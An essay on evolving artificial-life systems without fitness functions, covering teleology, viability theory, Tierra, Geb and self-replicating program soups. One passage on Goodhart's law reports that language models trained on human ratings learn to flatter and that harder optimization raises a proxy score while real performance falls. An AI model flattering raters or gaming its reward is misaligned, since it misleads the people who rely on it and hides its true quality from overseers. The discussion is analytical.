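# Evolving artificial systems without built-in goals: can selection by survival avoid teleology?

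## What it means to build an evolving system without purposes

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in artificial media, mostly computer programs. In many of its systems, a population of small programs or simulated creatures evolves. Its members copy themselves with occasional errors, some variants leave more copies than others, and the population changes over many generations. Programmers usually steer this process with a fitness function, which scores the variants by the designer's criteria to determine which ones reproduce. Some builders leave out the fitness function, along with any other goal, reward or goal-seeking agent, so that selection happens only through survival in the simulated environment. Whether the result is free of purpose depends partly on how selection works and partly on what counts as a purpose. Biologists and philosophers were arguing about both questions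 long before anyone could build such a system on a computer.

### How natural selection works

The usual short statement of the theory comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
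3. How much offspring contribute to later generations correlates with how much their parents did (heredity).

While these conditions hold, the population evolves. They include no goal, do not specify how inheritance works, and apply to things that are not organisms. In one of Lewontin's examples, Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so the mutant's share grew. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The experimenters chose the ingredients, but nobody had to inspect the molecules and pick out the better ones.

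Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that evolution by natural selection requires a trait to be heritable, but doesn't require fitness to be. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height then stops making any difference. Counting offspring can also mislead, because it ignores how quickly individuals reproduce. Suppose type A splits in two after one day and type B after two days. Every parent leaves two offspring, but after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32.

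Godfrey-Smith also notes that the standard conditions do not distinguish natural from artificial selection, and sees no fault in that. A kennel of greyhounds satisfies them as well as a pack of wolves does. This may be harmless for biology, but it means that the three conditions settle very little about purpose, since they can be met whether the selection is done by a breeder, who plainly has aims, or by a hard winter, which has none.

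In "Struggle for Existence", the third chapter of *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin explained that he chose the term natural selection "to mark its relation to man's power of selection". In the next chapter, he imagined wolves in a season when deer were their main prey. The swiftest and slimmest wolves would have the best chance of surviving, and he saw no more reason to doubt this than to doubt that breeders can make greyhounds faster. Breeders can do so through methodical selection, with a result in mind, or through what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which each owner tries to keep the best dogs without thinking of modifying the breed. The owner wants good dogs, but the breed changes in a definite direction that nobody intended.

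The comparison misled some readers. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, complained in a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866 that intelligent readers kept concluding that it needs the constant watching of an intelligent "chooser". He wanted to replace the term with Herbert Spencer's "survival of the fittest". According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, he crossed out "natural selection" throughout his own copy of Darwin's book and pencilled in the alternative. He argued that nature exterminates the most unfavourable variations more than it selects special ones, and extermination needs no chooser. In his reply of 5 July 1866, Darwin agreed about the advantages of Spencer's phrase but still saw some value in using a common term for natural and artificial selection. In later editions of the book, available at Darwin Online, he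 answered publicly that natural selection is "a false term" if taken literally, but that nobody objects when a writer speaks of gravity as ruling the planets.

That answer works well for wolves. It works less well for a simulated world, where somebody did write the conditions under which things die.

### What artificial-life research builds

Artificial life came together as a field after a workshop that Chris Langton organized in September 1987 (Dorin and Stepney, 2024, *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?*). Langton defined its subject as "life as it could be". The field's systems vary a good deal. *Microcosmos* (2026), a simulator of creatures in a viscous fluid, lists among its predecessors Tierra and Avida, in which programs evolve, and Boids, in which flocks form from simple local rules. In Tierra, self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, and parasites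 evolved among them.

A world called Geb is a more detailed example of evolution without a score. In *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, Channon and Damper describe a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each holding at most one creature. A small neural network, grown from an inherited string of bits, controls each creature. A creature has five possible actions: mate with the creature in front, kill it, turn left, turn right, or move forward. It disappears only when another creature kills it or a newborn takes its square.

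In every run, the first species to dominate consisted of creatures that turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Their neighbours' activity fed into their own networks, so they kept each other active. Creatures that Channon and Damper call rebels appeared later, and could turn to face a member of the dominant species and hold that direction while trying to kill and reproduce. Neither strategy was in the program. Running averages of killing and reproducing suggest that further species followed, but the evolved networks were too hard to analyse.

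Geb's makers describe its social intelligence as very rudimentary. In *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life*, Stepney (2025) finds that no virtual system yet meets all the requirements for life, though some are arguably partly alive.

### Teleology and teleonomy

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (goal or purpose), is explaining a thing by what it is for or what it aims at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) distinguishes two ancient versions. For Plato, a divine craftsman made the world and living things after an external model of the good. For Aristotle, the end toward which an animal develops is a property of the animal itself, so no craftsman is needed.

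By the twentieth century many biologists distrusted both versions, and they distrusted even more a newer idea, popular after Darwin, that evolution itself drives toward greater complexity. Yet organisms do behave as if they had goals, and biologists needed a way to describe this. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomy". According to Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, he wanted to say that a system is directed toward an end without implying that the end causes anything. Saying that fish have swim bladders because they need to stay buoyant, for example, can sound as if the need produced the organ.

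Teleonomy is the goal-directedness that natural selection produces in organisms and their activities, without any plan in evolution itself. Pittendrigh held that goal-directedness belongs to organized individuals. Evolution happens to populations, which lack that organization, so on his view it is not teleonomic even though it produces teleonomic things. Ernst Mayr, who took up the term, drew a similar line for a different reason. He argued that a bird starting its migration acts purposefully because a genetic program guides it, and that no program guides evolution.

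Dresow and Love doubt that biology needs the word "teleonomy". They think Pittendrigh misread Aristotle, who never claimed that needs produce organs. They also point out that nobody agrees on what "goal-directed" means, so the meaning of "teleonomy" is unclear too. This second objection is more damaging. The word still helps distinguish a process without a goal from a product with one, but it provides no test for which products have goals.

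### The design rule and the four places for a purpose

The phrase "non-agentic emergence" has no settled definition. It is most useful as the name for a design rule that the builder installs no goal, reward or goal-seeking agent, so any purposive behaviour must arise through variation and selection. The rule can be read weakly, as limiting only what the builder puts in, or strongly, as also requiring that no goals or agents evolve. A simulated world in which creatures evolve to hunt each other satisfies the weak reading, but it violates the strong one if hunting counts as pursuing a goal.

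People easily switch between the two readings. In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) makes "Non-Agentic Emergence" one of the pillars of a proposed AI system and insists that the system's units "do not try to do anything", which sounds like the strong reading. But Zare also predicts that intrinsic motivation will emerge in the system, which only the weak reading allows.

The ban on agents can exclude even a system that sets no goals for its inhabitants. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world without pre-specified objectives, in which agents shape their own activity. That world still arguably breaks the ban, because its builder imported ready-made agents, language models trained before they entered it.

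An evolving system could have purposes in four places, and it is easy to remove them from one and assume they are gone from all four. The first is the designer's mind. A carpenter makes a chair for sitting on, and we can call this a derived purpose because the chair has it only if someone made it or uses it for that end. The second is the selection process, as when a breeder keeps only the fastest dogs. The third is the evolved parts, such as a heart, which most people would say is for pumping blood. The fourth is the evolved individuals, such as a swallow flying south for the winter.

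Purposes can be present at one level of a system and absent at another. A heart can have a function without wanting anything. A greyhound breeder wants the dog to win races, while the dog wants to catch the hare. In unconscious selection, owners have their own purposes, but the breed changes without anyone intending it. Deleting a fitness function removes one obvious aim from the selection process but leaves the designer's reasons for building the system, which the weak reading allows. The weak reading also allows any purposes that evolve in parts or individuals, while the strong reading rules out at least the individuals' goals.

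### Why builders give up the fitness function

Channon and Damper (2000) give the fullest early argument that nobody can write the right fitness function, in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*. They want to evolve behaviour too complex for people to design by hand. Since we do not understand such behaviour well enough to program it, we need a system that outperforms its specification. A fitness function is also a specification, and it can select only for what it specifies. Anything truly new must therefore come from interactions among the creatures themselves, that is, from natural selection. In the paper on Geb, they apply the same reasoning to intelligence.

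Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried in 1996 to evolve schooling in simulated fish and failed. They reported that writing a score that captures schooling can be at least as hard as designing the fish's controller directly, which gives some support to evolving systems without a score. But they were most convinced by the explanation that their simulation was too simple for real schooling to arise, and removing the score would not have fixed that.

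Channon and Damper also discuss an experiment that mixes natural and artificial selection. In 1987, Sannier and Goodman put simple creatures in a world with two food-growing areas whose summers alternated. Creatures gained strength by eating, reproduced above one threshold of strength and died below another. Some became farmers, who stayed put, and others became nomads, who travelled between the areas and arrived in each for its summer. The nomads died out without farmers, because neglected farms yielded less, but the farmers could live without nomads. Channon and Damper credit all of this to the natural part of the selection.

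The claim that scores cannot produce emergence is the part of the argument most open to doubt. Channon and Damper concede that a fitness function can lead to solutions the experimenter never anticipated, but they do not count these as emergence in their sense, so the claim rests partly on a definition. A score can also specify an end while leaving the means open. Language models are a difficult case for the argument because their training begins with predicting the next word, an objective that specifies no particular skill, yet they now write working software and pass professional examinations, as Zare acknowledges. Channon and Damper could reply that the richness came from the human text and not from the score. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend more on having a rich enough environment than on having no objective.

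Another motive is the hope for open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing novel and increasingly complex outcomes. Once a population reaches the maximum of a fixed score, there is little pressure for it to change further. Creatures that evolve against each other have no such maximum, because each one's success changes the conditions for the rest. It is hard to establish whether a system is open-ended. *TerraLingua* observes that most definitions require researchers to specify in advance which things and dimensions they will measure, and that the interesting novelty may appear along some other dimension.

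The biggest worry in current AI is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops measuring well once it is used as a target. Human raters prefer confident, agreeable answers to honest expressions of uncertainty, so a language model that learns from their ratings learns to flatter. Zare cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues that measured the effect of Goodhart's law. As they optimized a language model harder against a learned model of human preferences, its score kept rising while its performance on what the score was meant to measure began to fall.

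Zare proposes having no such measure. The "OMEGA Shift" (from Optimization and Maximization to Emergence through Generative Autopoiesis, where autopoiesis means self-maintenance) would replace training toward objectives with what Zare calls cognitive ecologies. The proposed system, RECLAIM, starts with a population of identical small networks of 5 to 50 nodes that feed on streams of data. A network uses energy to process data, gains energy by compressing and predicting it well, and dissolves when its energy reaches zero. Mutation is random, and no human rates the output. The researcher acts like a forester, who controls soil, water and seed but does not design the trees. Zare expects analogical reasoning and specialized "cortical" regions to evolve, among other things, but the framework is so far theoretical.

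Zare's main evidence is that biological evolution produced general intelligence with no objective function. As far as we know, this happened only once, and it took about four billion years. Zare leaves open whether the same mechanisms can work on a practical timescale.

The claim that such a system could not game its objective is weaker. It does seem right that a system with no human rater cannot learn to flatter one. But Zare admits that the energy equation is "a designed selection criterion", and defends it because it measures whether a unit can sustain itself, not whether it complies with a human goal. Still, the equation gives units energy for compression and prediction because Zare expects these to lead to intelligence. If some units find a way to gain energy without becoming intelligent, they will flourish, and a researcher who hoped for intelligence will have much the same complaint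 as one whose reward function was gamed.

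## Selection by a score and selection by survival

Zare's energy equation is hard to classify as selection by a score or by survival, because nobody rates the networks but Zare decided what gives them energy. Other evolving systems raise the same difficulty, because designers differ in how much they specify about what determines which individuals reproduce. The systems range from those where the designer defines what makes a good individual to those where the designer writes little more than a programming language and even copying has to arise by accident.

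In 1989 the physicist Norman Packard distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic adaptation, a distinction Channon and Damper quote in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*. Extrinsic adaptation is "governed by a specified fitness function", while intrinsic adaptation happens "automatically" as many interacting subsystems evolve. Selection, then, is extrinsic when a criterion applied from outside the simulated world determines which individuals reproduce, and intrinsic when this depends on what happens to them within that world. Six methods of selection show that the distinction is less sharp than it sounds.

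### Scores for performance and scores for novelty

Using a fitness function requires the most from the designer. The program creates a random population, scores each member with this function, copies the high scorers with mutations, removes others to make room, and repeats this for many generations. In tournament selection, a common version, the program draws two individuals at random and lets the one with the higher score reproduce.

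To select by a score, the designer has to combine every requirement into one number. *Viability Evolution* (Mattiussi and Floreano, 2003) gives the example of an amplifier. Cost, gain, noise and efficiency all matter, so a fitness function has to fix how much extra noise a given increase in gain is worth. The function therefore ranks all possible amplifiers in a single order, which would be very hard for any engineer to do.

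Mattiussi and Floreano also point out that a fitness function reverses the order of causes in biology. A biologist counts the offspring that organisms leave and calls the result realized fitness, which exists only because some individuals have already reproduced more than others. A programmer starts with a score and has the program allocate offspring to match it. Gene frequencies can change in exactly the same way in both cases, so a record of the population would not show which had happened.

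A score can also change as the population evolves. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* describes a 1990 experiment in which Danny Hillis evolved programs for sorting lists of numbers together with the lists that tested them. Programs gained by sorting the lists correctly and lists gained when programs failed to sort them, so each population made the other's task harder. The resulting programs were better and faster than those that evolved against a fixed set of lists. The selection was still extrinsic, because Hillis had set the criteria for success and neither population could change them.

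Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search selects by a score but sets no target. The designer chooses how to describe behaviour, for example by where a robot ends up in a maze. A robot's score is the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. If most robots stop near the entrance, one that reaches a far corner scores highly, even if the exit is on the other side of the maze. Once many robots have reached that corner, ending up there gets a very low score.

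Novelty search looks like a good candidate for evolution without a goal because it has no target outcome, but the designer still decides what counts as different. If the program records only where robots stop, a robot gets no reward for finding a new way of walking there. Novelty search also breaks the rule against installing a reward, even on the weak reading, because it rewards novelty.

### Thresholds

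A minimal criterion replaces the ranking with a threshold, and every individual that meets it may reproduce. Mattiussi and Floreano explain the difference with two of Darwin's examples of the struggle for existence. When food is short, two dogs struggle with each other over which will eat. A plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, and its survival does not depend on how it compares with other plants. They call the dogs' struggle a selection event and the plant's an elimination event, though both affect which organisms leave offspring.

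They also mention Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which drive around on a tabletop. Someone copies the vehicles, sometimes with mistakes, and any vehicle that falls off the table is eliminated. A vehicle that circles slowly in the middle does as well as one that races along the edge, if both stay on the table.

A pass mark tends to preserve more variety than a ranking does. Ernst Mayr argued that picking only the best individuals keeps a small part of the variation among the parents, while removing those with obvious defects leaves many different survivors. A pass mark also makes extinction possible, because no individuals reproduce if none of them pass, whereas a ranking always has a top, however bad the population is. Mattiussi and Floreano consider this an advantage. They compare an experiment in which the population cannot die out to an unfalsifiable theory, and note that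 researchers often discard unsatisfying results from such experiments anyway.

Thresholds can be combined with other selection rules. *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition* (Maesani, Fernando and Floreano, 2014) mentions earlier methods in which individuals had to meet a minimum standard to survive, but selection still depended mostly on a score for novelty.

What the threshold measures matters a great deal. Falling off a table removes a vehicle without anyone inspecting it. A designer could just as well remove every vehicle that costs more than five dollars, and that rule would have the same logical form.

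### What it means to be viable

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as body temperature and blood sugar. An organism is viable at a given moment if all its essential variables are within their limits.

That definition covers only the present, and an animal can be within its limits and already doomed. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop a theory in 1976 that also covers the future. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, describe a system by two conditions that must hold at every time *t*:

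*x*′(*t*) ∈ *F*(*x*(*t*)) and *x*(*t*) ∈ *K*

Here *x* is the state of the system and *x*′ is the rate and direction of its change. *F*(*x*) is the set of possible changes from state *x*. This set can contain more than one change, so one starting state can lead to many futures. *K* is the set of states that lie within the limits. The viability kernel is the set of starting states from which at least one path stays in *K* for ever. The invariance kernel is the set of starting states from which every path stays in *K* for ever.

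Suppose a simulated creature can store up to 10 units of energy, uses one unit on each step, and dies if it has less than one unit left. A patch of food refills its store whenever it stands there. The viability kernel consists of the states in which the creature has more units of energy than steps to walk to the food. If it has 4 units and is five steps away, it is alive but outside the kernel, since no path can save it. With 6 units at the same distance it is inside, because it can arrive with one unit left. One step away from the food would then leave it with 5 units and six steps to go, which is outside the kernel. The invariance kernel is empty if the world is large enough, because the creature could always wander until it starved.

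Being in the viability kernel therefore means only that survival is possible. To survive, a system must also follow a path that stays inside the kernel. In an evolving population, inherited behaviour determines the path, and lineages whose behaviour leads out of the kernel die out.

Aubin developed viability theory partly as an alternative to optimal control, which scores every path and looks for the best. Aubin (1982) writes in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* that optimal control assumes that a decision maker operates the controls, that information about the future is available, and that all decisions, including conditional ones, are made at the start. Viability theory requires only that paths stay within the limits at each moment. While the state is well within the limits, the system can carry on as before. When the state is about to cross a limit, either the controls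 must change or the limits must widen; otherwise the system dies.

Aubin and colleagues describe this contrast in terms of purpose. Optimal control selects paths by "teleological objectives", while viability theory also allows selection that is "myopic, opportunistic, conservative and lazy". The second description fairly describes natural selection, which works without foresight. But they still keep some notion of purpose, since they suggest that complex organizations exist "to adapt to the environment".

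The mathematics works for any set *K*, wherever its limits come from. *K* might contain the states in which an animal stays alive, or those in which an investment portfolio keeps its value above a chosen minimum. An animal outside its limits dies whatever anyone thinks about it, whereas a portfolio below its minimum still exists but no longer meets its owner's goal.

### Viability Evolution and the low-pass filter

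Viability Evolution is a family of algorithms that select by limits of this kind. Mattiussi and Floreano proposed the idea in 2003, and Maesani and colleagues tested a version of it in 2014. Their main illustration is the design of a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. Three quantities determine whether a circuit *x* is viable. The gain-bandwidth product, GBW, combines how much the circuit amplifies with how wide a range of frequencies it handles. Pass-band flatness, PBF, is how far the amplification varies over the frequencies that should get through. Stop-band attenuation, SBA, is how strongly the circuit weakens the frequencies that should not. Each has a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*, and a circuit survives only if all three conditions hold:

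*L*(GBW) ≤ GBW(*x*) ≤ *U*(GBW)

*L*(PBF) ≤ PBF(*x*) ≤ *U*(PBF)

*L*(SBA) ≤ SBA(*x*) ≤ *U*(SBA)

A random circuit is very unlikely to meet the user's requirements, so the bounds start out loose:

1. The program generates random circuits and sets the bounds wide enough to include all of them.
2. Circuits produce mutated copies of themselves, and the parents stay in the population.
3. The program deletes every circuit that lies outside the bounds.
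4. Once the population has recovered, the program moves all the bounds toward the user's values, far enough to make at least 5% of the circuits non-viable.
5. It repeats this until the bounds reach those values, and then returns the survivors.

Suppose the user wants an attenuation of at least 40 decibels, and the first circuits range from 2 to 25. The lower bound starts at 2, so they all survive. When it rises to 4, the worst circuits die, while one with 5 decibels reproduces as readily as one with 25. When it rises to 10, the descendants of the 5-decibel circuit survive only if mutations have raised their attenuation to at least 10. A circuit whose pass band is too uneven dies however high its attenuation is, whereas under a fitness function that adds everything up, high attenuation could compensate for the unevenness.

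Viability here, however, is the designer's objective written as thresholds, and the user gets circuits with the requested properties. Maesani and colleagues compare the bounds to the operating ranges in a product's specifications, and Mattiussi and Floreano remark that a manufacturer's data sheet describes a device's viability set. A filter that blocks high frequencies badly is still a stable circuit, but the program deletes it because somebody wanted a better filter.

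The program still does some ranking. It never puts the surviving circuits in order, but it repeatedly finds the worst ones. To remove at least 5% of the circuits, it has to work out how far to move the bounds, and it removes those furthest from the target on at least one of the quantities.

The method still had practical advantages. Maesani and colleagues compared it with a conventional genetic algorithm on ten mathematical test problems. It maintained more genetic diversity on all ten and found more distinct solutions on nine, but needed about 1.4 times as many evaluations. On the circuit problem, it beat the conventional algorithm but only equalled NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for problems with several objectives. Some of the benefit came from an additional rule that gives members of small families a better chance to reproduce. Without that rule, the method found more solutions than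 the conventional algorithm on four problems and did about equally well on the others. So selecting by thresholds can preserve variety, and it saves the user from having to weigh one requirement against another, although the requirements themselves remain.

Mattiussi and Floreano recognized this limit. They wrote that a really creative solution might change what counts as viable, not only how an individual achieves viability. They concluded that the conditions for viability could come entirely from within the system only if its inhabitants were autonomous and reproduced themselves.

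### Worlds whose inhabitants copy themselves

Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, comes closer to that. It begins with one hand-written program, the ancestor, which copies itself elsewhere in the computer's memory. The programs take turns executing instructions, and random errors produce variants. When memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, mostly the oldest. No part of the system calculates how good a program is. A program that makes more copies of itself before the reaper deletes it leaves more descendants.

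Taylor accepts that this kind of competition can keep evolution going, but he is less impressed by the results. Most of the novelties in Tierra were more efficient code and new ways of exploiting neighbours, which he regards as variations on what was already there.

Ray's choices also remain visible in what evolved. The reaper reaches programs sooner if they commit certain errors, which Channon and Damper count as a degree of artificial selection. They also show that parasites were very easy to find. Programs in Tierra locate pieces of code by matching short patterns, and changing one bit in one of the ancestor's patterns is enough to turn it into a parasite that uses a neighbour's copying routine. Another one-bit change makes a host immune. Ray never rewarded parasitism, but he had written a language and an ancestor that put it one mutation away. (Avida, a later system on similar lines,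 goes further and gives programs extra running time for calculations that its designers chose.)

In other worlds, energy is the scarce resource. In Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld, creatures with neural networks move about, eat, fight and mate, and have to balance the energy they use against the energy they get from eating. Channon and Damper describe this conservation of energy as an "implicit fitness function". They are right that Yaeger's rules favor some ways of life over others, but the phrase is a little misleading because nobody scores the creatures for their energy.

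The version of Geb that Channon and Damper describe has no energy store. Reproduction is one of the five actions, and the limited resource is space. A newborn appears in the square beyond its parent's mate. If that square is occupied, the newborn replaces the mate, or dies if the mate is fighting. A creature that never stops fighting therefore can't be replaced this way. This may have helped the spinning fighters that dominated first in every run, though Channon and Damper attribute the fighters' success mainly to how hard they were to attack.

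Such details of reproduction can matter more than the landscape. Pichler (2009), in *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, built a world of this type and varied both. The diversity of evolved strategies depended on how creatures reproduced, especially on how closely reproduction was tied to survival. It hardly changed with the amount of energy available or the number of obstacles. A designer who writes no score still has to decide how reproduction works, and that decision can rule out whole classes of behaviour.

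### Soups in which copying has to arise

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts without a handwritten ancestor. Its "primordial soup" begins as 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language has only ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible bytes do nothing when run. In each round the system draws random pairs of programs, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program, and cuts it in half again. The instructions can copy and change any byte on the joined string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner.

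The soup has no births or deaths in the usual sense, because the number of strings never changes. A program ends when another overwrites it. If a string *S* happens to copy itself over whatever it meets, its partner *F* serves as food:

*S* + *F* → 2*S*

Such a program can spread quickly because it turns every string it meets into another copy. Stable self-replicators appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. None appeared in experiments with SUBLEQ, another minimal language, whose shortest hand-written replicators are much longer. So although the designer of a soup doesn't choose what will evolve, the choice of language can determine whether anything evolves.

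Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, and not through random initialization or mutation alone. Later work by some of the same researchers casts doubt on this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a program repeatedly beside random bytes and checks whether working copies persist, which let them find the first replicator in a soup even if it never spread. It appeared on average after the soup had produced about 5 million programs, while generating completely random strings took about 29 million. But when each byte had an even chance of being an instruction, random generation needed only 450,000 programs, and a further adjustment reduced this to 94,000.

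This result calls for some caution because the researchers used their knowledge of the language to make the adjustment. They made the byte with value 64 more common because it helps a program start reading and writing exactly one program-length apart. Still, the comparison shows that interaction in the soup was not an especially powerful way to find replicators, although they needed it to spread. When Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from building longer strings out of pieces copied earlier, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

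Selection begins once something copies itself fairly reliably. Before then, there are no parents whose traits offspring could inherit, so Lewontin's conditions hardly apply. Chance can produce the first replicator. From then on, programs that copy themselves well displace those that don't, without anyone programming the system to favor them.

A system can leave copying to chance and still have its designer's goals built in. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes such a system. Its programs also start as random bytes, and the system "never copies or reproduces programs". However, it checks whether they solve mathematical problems involving polynomials, and lets those that do interact more often. Over a million rounds, copying and problem-solving evolved together. Programs that could not copy themselves were overwritten however well they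 solved the problems, and among those that could, the solvers had the advantage. The system's builders specified less than Ray did about how copying works and much more about what the programs should be good at. How much a designer specifies can therefore differ from one aspect of a system to another.

Some things stay fixed even in the simplest soup of programs. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points to the interpreter, which determines what each instruction does. Programs can rewrite one another, but they cannot change how the interpreter carries out an instruction, such as one to copy a byte.

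### Can every survival rule be rewritten as a score?

There is a simple argument that none of these distinctions matter. If every individual that survives gets a score of 1 and every one that doesn't gets 0, then whenever survivors reproduce, the individuals with the highest score reproduce. Any survival rule can be scored this way, so on this argument every evolving system has an objective, and builders who leave out the fitness function have only hidden it.

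The rewriting is mathematically sound. Maesani and colleagues accept that their bounds can be seen as "binary fitness functions". De Lara, Martinet and Doyen (2010), in *Risque et durabilité*, prove a more general version for Aubin's theory. They assign each time step a 1 if the system is within all its limits and a 0 if it is not, then multiply these numbers together. The product is 1 only if the path never leaves the limits, and otherwise it is 0. The viability kernel is exactly the set of starting states from which the highest attainable product is 1. They also give a version that counts the time steps spent outside the limits, in which the kernel contains the states from which this count can be kept at zero. The count is more informative for an economy, which can recover from a crisis, than for a creature that dies the first time it runs out of energy.

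De Lara and colleagues call these optimization problems "degenerate" because they generally have no unique solution. All viable paths score the same, so a creature that barely avoids starvation for its whole life ties with one that is always well fed. One could therefore object that a survival rule isn't much of an objective, since it ranks all survivors equally.

That objection fails once chance is involved. De Lara and colleagues show that the probability of staying within the limits can then rank ways of making decisions. If one inherited strategy survives a drought in 90% of cases and another in 60%, survival distinguishes between them by degree. Evolving worlds are full of chance, so their builders should not rely on the claim that survival provides no ranking.

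A better reply is that the argument applies equally to processes that have no aim. After a storm, we can give 1 to every pebble still on the beach and 0 to every pebble the waves carried off. The remaining pebbles have the highest possible score, but the storm wasn't trying to keep them. If we can write a score for anything that persists, the existence of a score is no evidence of an aim. We need to know whether the score causes the selection or only records it, who set it, and whether it changes with the population.

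| Way of selecting | Does the score cause the selection? | Who sets the standard? | Does it change with the population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness function | Yes | The designer | Usually not, but it does in contests like Hillis's |
| Novelty search | Yes | The designer, by choosing what counts as different | Yes |
| Minimal criterion | Yes, if a program applies the test | The designer | Not if the threshold is fixed |
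| Viability Evolution | Yes | The user, who chooses the final bounds | The pace of tightening does, but the final bounds do not |
| Self-copying worlds | Mostly not | The designer writes the rules, and competitors affect what it takes to survive | Yes |
| Program soup without tasks | No | The designer writes the language, and the other programs do the rest | Yes |

To see whether a score causes deaths or only records them, we can imagine deleting it. If we delete the calculation of the three quantities from the filter program, circuits stop dying. Deleting a researcher's list of which programs survived in the soup changes nothing there, because the programs overwrite each other anyway. Mattiussi and Floreano make a similar point that in nature, an organism is eliminated by ceasing to be viable. In most evolutionary computing, the experimenter has to eliminate it in a separate step.

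Simulated energy is a harder case. When a creature's energy reaches zero, a line of code detects this and deletes the creature, so a test does cause its death. But everything in a simulated world happens because of some line of code, including one program overwriting another. If that were enough to make selection extrinsic, no selection in a computer could be intrinsic, and the distinction would be useless.

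For energy, then, more depends on who set the standard and why. Someone who asks for a filter wants the properties that the program tests. A builder who makes creatures die at zero energy may only want a world in which they have to eat, and may have no opinion about how they should do it. The same line of code can also serve a more definite plan if the builder sets how much energy each behaviour uses and gains so that only the desired behaviour provides enough to live on.

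Whether the standard changes with the population matters less to the question of purpose. Hillis's contest changed constantly, even though Hillis had decided what both sides were competing at. A drought doesn't depend on how many plants are exposed to it, yet nobody set it. Change matters more to whether evolution continues because, as Mattiussi and Floreano observe, fixed limits mainly preserve a population that already meets them.

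By these tests, Zare's proposed system is closer to the filter than to the soup, because Zare chose the conditions for survival with intelligence in mind. Networks could survive only by compressing data, but they would be free to find their own ways of doing it, which is probably more freedom than a fitness function for intelligence would give them.

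## Whether selection itself aims at anything

A greyhound breeder has a goal, and Zare has one for the networks in RECLAIM. Both goals belong to people, so they don't settle whether a selection process could have a goal of its own, as a homing torpedo arguably does after launch. Most biologists say that natural selection has no goal. They are probably right, but the answer depends on what it takes to have one. Selection passes some of the main tests that biologists and philosophers have proposed and fails others, and on some tests the result also differs between artificial systems.

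### Programs that encode an end

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, distinguished a migrating bird from evolution on the grounds that only the bird has a program. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species without ever seeing another cowbird, yet it seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent. Mayr explains that its DNA contains a program for recognizing them. A gosling's program is less specific, and makes it accept the first moving thing it can follow as its parent.

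*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes Mayr's mature view. On this view, a goal-directed process follows an evolved program that encodes the endpoint at which the process stops, such as a salmon's arrival in the stream where it hatched. Since the program exists before the process begins, no future event has to cause an earlier one. Mayr used the word "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end state merely by following natural laws. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) mentions two of his examples, a rock that falls until something stops it and a hot piece of iron that cools.

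Natural selection has no such program, so it fails this test. Mayr wrote that when an organism is well adapted, neither its ancestors nor any outside agency intended it to be.

Artificial evolution doesn't fail Mayr's test so easily, because he counted a programmed computer as an individual that can act purposefully, and every simulated world runs on one. The result depends on whether the computer's program encodes an endpoint. The program that evolves low-pass filters does, since it contains the user's final bounds and stops when it reaches them. The primordial soup has no endpoint, and a run ends when the researchers stop it. So by Mayr's test, selection has a goal in the filter program but not in the soup.

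The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that some programmed processes, such as the knee reflex, don't seem to have goals. Okasha's main objection is that genomes react to their surroundings too much for "program" to be more than a metaphor. This is a serious problem for Mayr's account of birds, but a less serious one for computers, which literally run programs.

### Plasticity, persistence and the marble

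Nagel proposed identifying goal-directed systems by two features of their behavior, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that the system can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points. Persistence means that it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. His standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove more water from the blood when we drink a lot and the muscles release more water into it when we sweat.

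Selection often behaves this way. Suppose dark beetles always survive better than pale ones on a stretch of black rock. The population will become mostly dark whether it starts with many dark beetles or only a few, unless they are very rare and die out by chance. If a flood kills most of the dark ones, their share will grow again.

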